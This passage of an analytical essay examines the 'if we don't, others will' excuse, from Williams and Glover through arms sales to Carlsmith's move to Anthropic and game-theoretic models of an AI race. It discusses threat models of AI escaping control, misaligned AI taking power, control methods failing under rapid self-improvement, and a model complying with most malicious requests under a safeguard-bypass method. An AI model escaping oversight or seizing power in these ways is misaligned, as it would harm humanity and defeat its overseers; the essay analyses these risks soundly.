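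Utilitarians can reply that George's taking the job has remote effects, such as the precedent it sets for other chemists. According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, Williams gave precedent little weight because George's situation is relatively private. That seems fair for George, but much less fair for a large company or a government, whose decisions others in the field watch.

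### What the sum comes to

Refusing to carry out a harmful project can make a large difference even if someone else will probably do it anyway. Suppose that a project would kill 10,000 people, and that if I refuse to carry it out, there is a 95% chance that someone else will. Refusing then saves 0.05 × 10,000, or 500 lives in expectation, and nobody would call an action that kills 500 people negligible if those were the only deaths.

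That sum assumes that the replacement would do the same work equally well and on the same date. More generally, if I would cause *H* deaths, and a replacement who would cause *H′* deaths would step in with probability *r*, then refusing saves an expected *H* − *rH′* lives. This number changes a good deal with the details.

| Assumption about the replacement | Calculation | Expected lives saved by refusing |
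|---|---|---|
| Same skill, same date | 10,000 − 0.95 × 10,000 | 500 |
| Less skilled, so that 8,000 die | 10,000 − 0.95 × 8,000 | 2,400 |
| More reckless, so that 12,000 die | 10,000 − 0.95 × 12,000 | −1,400 |
| Same skill but a year later, with a 10% chance that a defence arrives first | 10,000 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 10,000 | 1,450 |

Who the replacement would be matters more here than the exact chance of being replaced. If I would cause 10,000 deaths by proceeding, and a replacement would cause the same number, raising the chance of replacement from 95% to 99% lowers the expected benefit of refusing from 500 lives to 100. But even at 95%, a replacement who would cause just over 5% more deaths than I would cancels the benefit. Someone who justifies proceeding because others would do it anyway therefore needs to know a lot about who would replace them, and people usually know less about that than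 about whether anyone would.

Refusing can also affect the chance of replacement. If an employer asks ten people who could do the job, one after another, and each has an independent 74% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.74^10, or about 5%. The employer fills the post about 95% of the time even though most candidates would turn it down, so high replaceability doesn't mean the profession approves of the work. If a well-publicised refusal raised each candidate's chance of refusing to 80%, the chance that all ten refuse would rise to about 11%. The refusal would then save about 1,070 lives, roughly double the original figure.

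The hardest complication is that the actors are forecasting each other. Suppose that only two laboratories could carry out the project, and each is 95% sure the other would do it alone. Each calculates that its own refusal would save 500 lives in expectation, or 5% of 10,000. But if both refused, all 10,000 people would live, which is 9,000 more than the two estimates combined. The arithmetic is correct, but each laboratory treats the other's choice as fixed when the other may be basing that choice on the same calculation. The figure of 500 is therefore wrong for either laboratory to use if the two can talk to each other.

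### Glover's replies to the excuse

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is the classic treatment of this excuse. Glover defends consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter in judging actions, so he can't say that weapons work is wrong whatever happens. He begins with a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but who correctly says that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover finds this excuse alarming because it would also cover hired killers and torturers, since somebody else is always willing to do their work.

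Glover first separates the argument that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any individual villager. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Each bandit's share is a hundred beans, or one lunch.

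The principle doesn't settle George's case, because he would take a place that somebody else would otherwise fill, and the total would stay the same or even fall. But some projects that people defend as replaceable are more like the beans. When a fifth company starts building a dangerous technology, the other four do not stop, so the newcomer adds its own chance of an accident and perhaps some extra pressure to hurry. It contributes to the risk even if the technology would have arrived without it.

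Glover thinks "What if everyone did that?" fails as a reply to the common excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a fair description of the act has to include the fact that others will do it anyway. The question then becomes what would happen if every suitable scientist took a job that would otherwise go to someone equally qualified, and the answer is the same as for one scientist alone. Other philosophers limit how much of other people's behaviour may go into the description, but Glover replies that ignoring it can be disastrous. For example, a state in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it concludes that every state should, and be destroyed because the others kept their weapons.

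Glover also doubts that appealing to fairness helps. If eight people are pushing a car uphill and one stops, the rest have to push harder, but nobody finds it harder to vote because a neighbour stays at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, points out that he assumes unfairness matters only when it burdens someone. Someone who objects to free riding may think it is wrong even when nobody has to work harder.

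Glover gives more weight to side effects. A conscientious scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, while the rival candidates probably care less about whether their work is useful. Refusing may therefore improve the world even if the weapons laboratory loses nothing. Taking the job also makes such work more respectable among colleagues, whereas refusing on principle does a little to discredit it and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Rival candidates who are turned down will complain about the shortage of jobs, not about weapons research.

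Glover is sceptical of the scientist who plans to take the job and work as slowly as possible. The plan means deceiving an employer for years, and Glover thinks few people could keep the habit of deceit confined to the office. The scientist might also become so disgusted with himself that he was less able to act morally at all. This is a problem for the utilitarian advice to George, since part of the case for taking the job is that he would do it badly.

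Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win and so gains more. Nobody can say in advance which refusal, if any, will start a spiral. Glover argues that a careful consequentialist should count this possibility, which people leave out when they say "it makes no difference".

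These considerations give scientists good reasons to refuse in ordinary cases, but Glover acknowledges exceptions. The side effects may favour taking the job if a scientist is obscure and has a large family, no influence and no prospect of other work, which is very nearly George's situation. Glover says we should accept the excuse in such cases, but adds that it might be better not to publicise this. He worries that people who are less careful or more self-interested would apply the excuse where it doesn't fit, and the history of its use offers some support for that worry.

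### Selling arms

Governments have for decades defended selling weapons to repressive states by arguing that someone else would sell them anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, warning in July 2002 that if Britain stopped, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". In 2014, after police in Hong Kong had used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

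The political philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), calls this the inconsequence argument and asks what a seller would have to know to make it. The seller has to know not only that other suppliers exist, but also how much they can deliver and when, what they charge, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. Price matters because a cheaper offer leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. Britain has sometimes issued open licences, including one for Hong Kong in 2015, that put no limit on the quantity sold. Under such a licence, the government doesn't know how much it has allowed a company to sell, so it can hardly know that the sales make no difference.

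Christensen also argues that we should start by presuming that refusing would make a difference. Buyers usually choose a supplier because it offers something its competitors do not, such as better quality or a lower price, so an order is some evidence that the supplier is hard to replace. The same applies to a scientist whom a laboratory has gone to great trouble to recruit. The Campaign Against Arms Trade's *They say*, a guide for people writing to their members of parliament, similarly denies that other countries could easily replace British weapons. This is plausible for combat aircraft, which need parts and maintenance from their maker for decades, but much less so for tear gas.

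Sometimes the replacement is worse. In the early 2000s the Canadian company Talisman, under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, sold its share of an oil venture in Sudan whose revenues were helping to pay for a civil war. India's state oil company, which was less open to such pressure, bought the share. The oil revenue continued, and the Canadian government lost some of its influence in Khartoum. The outcome might have been different if the campaigners had been able to put pressure on most of the potential buyers.

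Even when another seller would make the same sale, Christensen thinks that making it can add a different kind of harm. By offering weapons to a brutal government, a seller shows the victims that it cares little about them, and unlike sales, offers don't replace one another. If five countries invite the same regime to five arms fairs, each invitation is a further insult. I expect most victims would mind the weapons considerably more than the invitations, and Christensen accepts that such harms don't settle the matter alone. But they mean that the seller's choice still makes some difference.

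### When the national interest is the test

Criteria for public research funding can build in the excuse that someone else would do the research anyway. "Responsible research and innovation" is an approach to science policy under which research is judged on whether it is ethically acceptable and desirable for society. Weckert, Rodriguez Valdes and Soltanzadeh (2016), in *A problem with societal desirability as a component of responsible research and innovation*, point out that "society" could mean one country or the whole world. Research may be good for the country that funds it and bad for everyone else. This conflict is simpler when the world would be better off if the country held back. Weckert and colleagues concentrate on the harder case, in which holding back would not make the world better off because another country would do the research anyway.

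They argue that a requirement of societal desirability then supports the "if we don't, others will" argument, even though the argument appears to justify morally dubious conduct. Suppose a research programme will do the world 100 units of harm whoever runs it, and bring 5 units of benefit to whichever country does. A funding agency that regards the harm as inevitable will count only the 5 units of benefit, so the programme looks desirable. Agencies in other countries can reason in the same way, and if they do, each will be right that somebody else was about to fund it. Requiring the programme to be desirable for the world as a whole would remove the bias towards national benefit, but the agency would still have to judge how replaceable its own programme is.

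### Complicity and integrity

Consequentialists care about what would have happened otherwise, while people who believe in complicity care about what a person took part in. A getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting. On this view, the next candidate's willingness to take the job does not change George's own part in the weapons.

Glover discusses a version of this view from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that a brave individual can refuse to take part in a lie, so that even if it comes to rule the world, it does so without that person's help. Glover admires people who live like this but rejects the principle, because the person who refuses keeps their own hands clean while someone else is likely to suffer for it. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who is holding an onion while an angel uses it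 to pull her out of a burning lake. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

Williams had anticipated the charge of self-indulgence, and said it persuades only someone who already sees the situation as a consequentialist does. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he does not experience it as an unpleasant sensation to weigh against his salary. Glover replies that such feelings can be mistaken. An atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and can decide that the guilt is misplaced without losing integrity. That is a good reason to examine one's reluctance, but it hardly shows that a reluctance to develop nerve gas is misplaced.

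Two cases in Christensen's article help show how much each side can concede. Williams also described a traveller, Jim, who comes upon a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier offers to spare nineteen if Jim shoots one. Many people who reject consequentialism think Jim may accept, but they would not let him shoot someone from a neighbouring village whom the soldier had no plans to kill. So it matters to them too that the victim will die anyway. In a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros, the soldier means to kill just one villager and offers Jim some jelly beans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off if Jim agrees, yet agreeing is surely wrong. A consequentialist can appeal to the effect on Jim's character, but that seems a weak explanation of why the killing is wrong.

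Christensen notes that Jim has to intend the villager's death, while an arms exporter who only wants the money would be just as happy if rebels blew up the weapons on delivery. Christensen still suspects that the sale is disrespectful, because it treats the victims' vulnerability as a chance to make money. Funeral directors also earn a living from misfortune, but they do it by relieving some of the distress.

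If inevitability can help to excuse Jim when he saves nineteen people but not when he earns jelly beans, it matters what an actor gains by doing what someone else would otherwise do. A laboratory that enters a dangerous field for profit or prestige, on the grounds that others will do so anyway, is uncomfortably close to the jelly bean case. One that enters to reduce the danger to everyone exposed is closer to the case of the nineteen villagers, but its excuse is weaker than Jim's because the soldier has told Jim exactly what will happen, while the laboratory is guessing. Some philosophers add that a person who takes part to keep out somebody worse still acts against a serious moral reason and so owes something in return, which can include saying openly that the work is objectionable, supporting rules that would make the choice unnecessary, and compensating people whom the work harms.

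### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he had worked on the risks of advanced AI for about seven years, to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justifications appeal to "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He added that this justification has bad versions, such as wanting to be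 "part of the action".

Carlsmith considered replaceability for both the company and himself. He judged that a world without Anthropic would probably be worse, because Anthropic is unusually likely to do things such as publish safety research and push for good regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and noted that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. This is Glover's point about the scientist's alternative research, applied on a much larger scale. Carlsmith also argued that a person can do good inside an organisation that does net harm. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but a particular job can push the other way.

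Carlsmith also considered whether Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every developer to follow, which would be to stay out of the race. He rejected this because some developers say they will proceed whatever anyone else does, and their choices do not depend on reasoning like Anthropic's. This is a good reason not to expect a universal halt, but a weaker reason to reject this kind of reasoning altogether, because other developers and their safety staff may well be thinking along the same lines as Carlsmith. If enough of them refused for the same reasons, fewer developers would proceed, and those that did would probably have less talent.

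One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Carlsmith's post fully justified *not* working at Anthropic, and that he had overlooked the option of opposing the company by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were. The critic was right to ask about alternatives, because a job isn't necessarily the best one available just because someone else would take it. Carlsmith had said he was unsure whether his was, but chose not to explain his thinking about other jobs in the post.

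In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company when he might have to judge that further training was unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would take the shares for now, partly for their value as donations and partly for his own and his family's security, and would keep the decision under review. His frank answer also shows why we should be wary of judgments about replaceability from people who profit by them. George's poverty in Williams's example makes it easier to sympathise with him, but it also gives him a motive to believe the older chemist.

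Readers also asked when Anthropic should leave the race, since Carlsmith had said that such a time might come. One of them quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it only *might* be able to take over the world and *might* want to, he thought the decision should depend on "what can you accomplish by pausing?" He thought a pause would be worthwhile if it led to regulation or persuaded other companies to stop, but not if people laughed at it. Under this rule, a company that expects its rivals to carry on would keep going with an AI that it thinks might be capable of taking over the world, and the company itself makes that forecast about its rivals.

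## Whether it is better that we get there first

George's best reason for taking the weapons job was that the next candidate would do more harm. Governments and companies reason the same way about rivals when they argue that it is worse if the rival gets there first (premise 2) and that proceeding improves the outcome by more than the risk it adds (premise 3). York examined the hydrogen bomb race with both premises in mind and concluded that a few months either way would have mattered little. Advocates of racing to advanced AI think a few months could matter enormously in their case.

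### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for reaching superintelligence first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide that advantage because it would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, able to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

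Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, or even a few months if AI is rapidly improving itself. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't show that a lead would be decisive against a country that has them. He argues that it would, since better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

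A rival's lead is more frightening if the rival is a dictatorship. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. A ruler with obedient robots and AI that detected disloyalty would not need them, and might never lose power. Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership, *2028* (2026), also argues that the need for human enforcers has limited repression, and cites China's use of facial recognition in Xinjiang as an early sign of what could replace them. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracies partly because he does not know what the right values are and thinks free societies are better at correcting their mistakes.

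Advanced AI might also cure diseases and make people much richer, in which case delaying it would harm people too. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" envisions a century of scientific progress in about a decade. Amodei also wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He calls this strategy the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark objects in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm American security, regardless of its ethics.

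The US government gives more modest reasons. The introduction to its 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2025), says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". It compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won without dominating the Soviet Union. The government's web page for the plan describes turning the current lead into an enduring alliance. These are reasons to want to be ahead, but they would justify accepting much less danger than the prospect of permanent subjugation would.

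Finally, racing might help with safety, an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present and then reject. Researchers often cannot tell whether a safety method that works on a weak system will work on a stronger one, so they need strong systems to study. Strong systems could also do some of the research. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher that would help align more powerful AI, although it disbanded the team a year later. If progress in safety depends on progress in capabilities, slowing down delays both, and a country may give up its lead for little extra safety.

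### A formula for the comparison

We can compare racing with holding back by asking how likely each is to end in catastrophe, how likely each is to make us first, and how good the possible outcomes are. Let *d* be the chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, and *p* our chance of being first. *U* is the value of our success and *T* the value of the rival's, and the letters R and N stand for racing and not racing. Racing is better only if

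(1 − d_R)[p_R·U + (1 − p_R)·T] > (1 − d_N)[p_N·U + (1 − p_N)·T]

The square brackets contain the average value of the outcome if no catastrophe happens. Multiplying by 1 − *d* allows for the chance that one does.

Suppose our success is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and racing raises our chance of being first from 50% to 80% but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. If the rival's success is worth 60, racing has an expected value of 0.8 × (80 + 12) = 73.6 and holding back has an expected value of 0.9 × (50 + 30) = 72, so racing is slightly better. If the rival's success is worth 80, holding back is better, with an expected value of 81 compared with 76.8 for racing. The two options are equal when the rival's success is worth about 65.5.

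So two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about racing, because one thinks a world led by Beijing would be 60% as good as one led by Washington and the other thinks 80%. More intelligence about Chinese laboratories won't resolve that disagreement. *T* also depends on whose interests we count. An official who counts only American interests will usually choose a lower *T* than someone who counts everyone's.

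People have held extreme views about *T* before. When physicists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, who had warned of German bombs in 1943, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies instead that *T* is below zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it.

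*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which a government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it does not. The government considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. But suppose that China would keep its system under control, and that a world where nobody builds superintelligence is as good as an American success. Then waiting is better if a Chinese victory is less than half as bad as losing control.

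The other numbers can change the answer too. The table starts from the example with *T* = 60 and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Racing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 72 |
| Racing raises our chance of being first only to 60% | 67.2 | 72 |
| Racing brings a 25% chance of catastrophe | 69 | 72 |
| Our success is worth 80 | 60.8 | 63 |
| The rival's success is worth 20 | 67.2 | 54 |

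An earlier cure for cancer counts in favour of racing, but the formula leaves it out. If delay reduces the value of either side's success by 5%, the score for holding back in the example with *T* = 80 falls from 81 to just under 77, almost level with racing. Someone who expects very large medical benefits soon could reasonably prefer racing for that reason alone, but only if the benefits depend on the extra speed and not just on the technology arriving.

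The formula also gives each policy a single risk of catastrophe, but the risk may depend on who gets there first. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In an American government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse and are weak evidence about who could control a superintelligence, but they give some support to the worry that the rival would be more careless if it won.

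Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if we win a race and 40% if the rival wins. If we have an 80% chance of winning, the overall risk is 20%. Now suppose holding back cuts our own risk to 5% but leaves the rival's at 40%, and each side is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is then 22.5%, so holding back is more dangerous even though it makes us more careful. This is probably the best argument for racing, but it assumes that the rival would be just as reckless without a close competitor. If the rival's risk fell to 25%, the overall risk of holding back would be 15%.

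### Losing control of the winner

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and argue that this makes racing much more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own country if it escaped control. Escape would also be more likely, because an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such a lead before others could catch up or intervene. Control methods might stop working as the AI improved, and there would be little time to invent new ones. So raising the value of winning also raises *d*, and we cannot choose a low *T* while holding the other numbers fixed.

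Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes safety research less useful, drawing on a simple model by Carlsmith. In the model, development is safe as long as the capabilities of AI systems stay within the range people know how to handle. Researchers can test whether a system is about to leave that range, but the test helps only if someone can then stop or slow down, and a country determined to be first has a strong reason to carry on. Racing also leaves less time for research, since if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

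Safety research needs advanced systems, but it also needs time to study them. The need for advanced systems is a reason to build stronger ones eventually, but not to build them as fast as possible.

Safety research would not remove every danger in any case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

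- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- People use obedient AI to seize power.
- A country goes to war to prevent its rival from getting AI.
- Repeated disruptions bring down the systems on which societies depend.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control.

If each of the five risks had a 4% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Eliminating the first would only reduce that to about 15%. The others call for laws, institutional changes and treaties, such as one between the United States and China. These take time, and AI can speed them up only so much.

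### War before anyone wins

If a country's lead would let it disarm everyone else, the others have a reason to attack while they still can. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival might risk a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. They see three ways the United States could race without much danger of such a strike, and find problems with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. It might keep its progress secret, but so large a project would be visible in its electricity use, supply chains and hiring. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

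Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments have taken comparable risks before. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, and President Kennedy put the chance of such a war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

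War could also start by mistake. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they find it much harder to judge how capable an AI system is or what it adds to a rival's forces. Each side might believe it would win, and one might not know that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. But a government that feared losing its missiles might still be quicker to use them in a crisis.

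A war that killed 100 million people would leave much of value in the world, so giving it a value of zero in the formula overstates the loss. But the added risk of war should count against racing, and people who argue for racing often leave it out.

Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least early on. To address this, he proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons, and in return it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. The offer is sensible from a position of strength, but the most dangerous time is before victory is certain. China would also have to trust a promise from a country about to gain the power to break it at will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think distrust of this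 kind makes preventive war particularly plausible.

### Power at home

Winning the race could end democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman point out that the people in charge of the winning AI, whether they ran a company or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China. They could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone can today. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" who wrote the US Constitution, but an American president with obedient robot soldiers would no more need human cooperation than a Chinese leader would.

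Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would have to follow constitutional principles that overrode its operators' instructions, just as we expect soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Deciding on those principles would take time and public debate, and a secret crash programme would allow little of either. They also doubt that any limits could restrain so much power.

Racers can reply that a democracy starts with courts, elections and a free press, so its victory would be better than a dictatorship's. That seems right, but with the probabilities in the original example, racing is worthwhile only if our success is worth at least one and a half times as much as the rival's. Someone who expects superintelligence to weaken democracy wherever it is built may prefer an American victory without thinking it is worth that much more.

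### Whether a lead lasts and what it decides

Racing helps only if the leader can keep its discoveries from rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which protects against the most determined operations by well-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three and think a few months' work is very unlikely to raise them to four or five. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor. He thinks someone could explain the crucial methods in a one-hour call, and that China could steal an automated AI researcher and then overtake the United States by being less careful with it. He concludes that the laboratories need strict security. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, while one that cannot may feel forced to attack.

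Anthropic places more weight on computing power, which is harder to steal than an idea. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies get around export controls by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. In one case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic thinks that stopping both this evasion and the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

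But that is mainly an argument for slowing the rival, which a country can do without taking more risks at home. In the example with *T* = 60, suppose chip controls raise our chance of being first from 50% to 70% if we hold back, and from 80% to 90% if we race. Holding back now scores 79.2 and racing 76.8, so holding back becomes the better choice. The calculation leaves out any extra danger from a Chinese government that regards the controls as an attack, and the possibility that companies under less pressure would simply use the time to earn more money.

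A lead might also make little difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Rivals can catch up by copying, while the leader has to make each new discovery itself. Military strength also depends on producing large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Even rapid AI self-improvement would not necessarily give a country a decisive advantage, because the country would need to keep control of the AI, and rapid improvement makes losing control more likely.

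Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage". If so, coming second is less dangerous because the loser can recover, which means *T* is higher than Aschenbrenner assumes and the case for taking large risks is weaker. Still, an advantage can be valuable without being decisive. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had developed something like its Mythos model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired its security flaws.

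The critics therefore argue that pursuing a decisive lead invites war and loss of control, while a lead that isn't decisive is worth less. This argument is stronger against Aschenbrenner, who expects an overwhelming advantage within a few years or even months, than against Anthropic, which wants a steady lead of a year or two. It is also weaker because nobody knows whether a lead would be decisive. A government that sees a 20% chance of a decisive lead has a reason to stay close to the frontier, though not necessarily to accelerate, and its rival may find the same 20% too uncertain to start a war over.

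### Spending the lead on safety

On safety, Aschenbrenner mainly argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it. It might pause for six months while AI was improving itself, or give a large share of its computers to safety research. A country with a rival right behind it could do neither. Anthropic likewise expects close competition to push companies into releasing products before testing them properly, and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

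In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners, and Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. This is a small example of how a lead can give defenders time to prepare, provided that whoever has it delays a wider release.

The formula shows what a larger version might achieve. Suppose a racing country spends enough of its lead to cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, which lowers its chance of being first from 80% to 70%. With *T* = 60, its score rises from 73.6 to 74.8. Holding back becomes better only when *T* exceeds about 74, up from 65.5. So a country has a stronger case for racing if it really would spend its lead this way.

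It is much less clear that anyone would use that lead to slow down. A government that has raced because every month might be decisive will find it hard to give up six months. It also won't know exactly how large its lead is, and a single theft could wipe it out. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

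The lead also has to be long enough to leave time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks two years would be enough, but he wrote that with a two-month lead, "we have no margin at all for safety." Anthropic said in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and Graylin put the lead that spring at two to three months.

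## What game theory says about races with shared risk

The formula in the last section compared racing with holding back but took the rival's reaction as fixed. The rival is making the same comparison about us, and each side's best choice may depend on the other's. Game theory is the study of such decisions. We can use it to work out what must be true of the payoffs for "they will race, so we must" to be good advice, though not to predict what Beijing or OpenAI will do.

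### Three games

Two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign numbers to the ranking of outcomes that underlies the case for racing. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters, and this order makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so racing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3.

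Changing one payoff produces a different game.

| Our payoff if | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| only we race | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both race | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. A side whose rival holds back now does better by holding back too, so each side wants to do whatever the other does. Restraint still requires a lot of trust, because with these payoffs racing is the better choice for any side that thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to race.

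In the game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves, the worst outcome is that both sides race. Each side wants to do the opposite of the other. A country that is certain its rival will race should hold back and accept a payoff of 0, because racing too would bring −1.

The argument from competition justifies racing without evidence about the rival only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the case for racing depends on premise 1. Racing makes sense if the rival would race even if we held back, but if it is racing only because it expects us to, both sides are stuck in an outcome neither wants. In chicken, premise 1 supports the opposite conclusion, because the best response to a rival that will race regardless is to hold back. Someone who says "they will build it anyway" has usually made the unstated assumption that racing is better than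 letting the rival win.

AI executives have sometimes described their situation as a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to pause if the others did, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by carrying on while the others paused. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh recount an example in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Their answers did not commit either of them to pausing.

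### What a shared disaster does to the payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma above leaves out the risk of disaster. Suppose that each side that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that lowers both sides' payoffs by *L*. If only one side races, it gets 4 − 0.1*L* and the other gets −0.1*L*. If both race, each gets 2 − 0.2*L*.

| Our payoff if | *L* = 0 | *L* = 15 | *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
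| both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| only we race | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| only the rival races | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| both race | 2 | −1 | −4 |

The prisoner's dilemma disappears at *L* = 10, where the risk of racing alone cancels the 1 point it gains. At *L* = 15 the game has become a stag hunt. At *L* = 20 racing stops being the best reply to a racing rival. At *L* = 30 holding back is the dominant strategy, so even a country with a reckless rival should not add to the danger by racing too.

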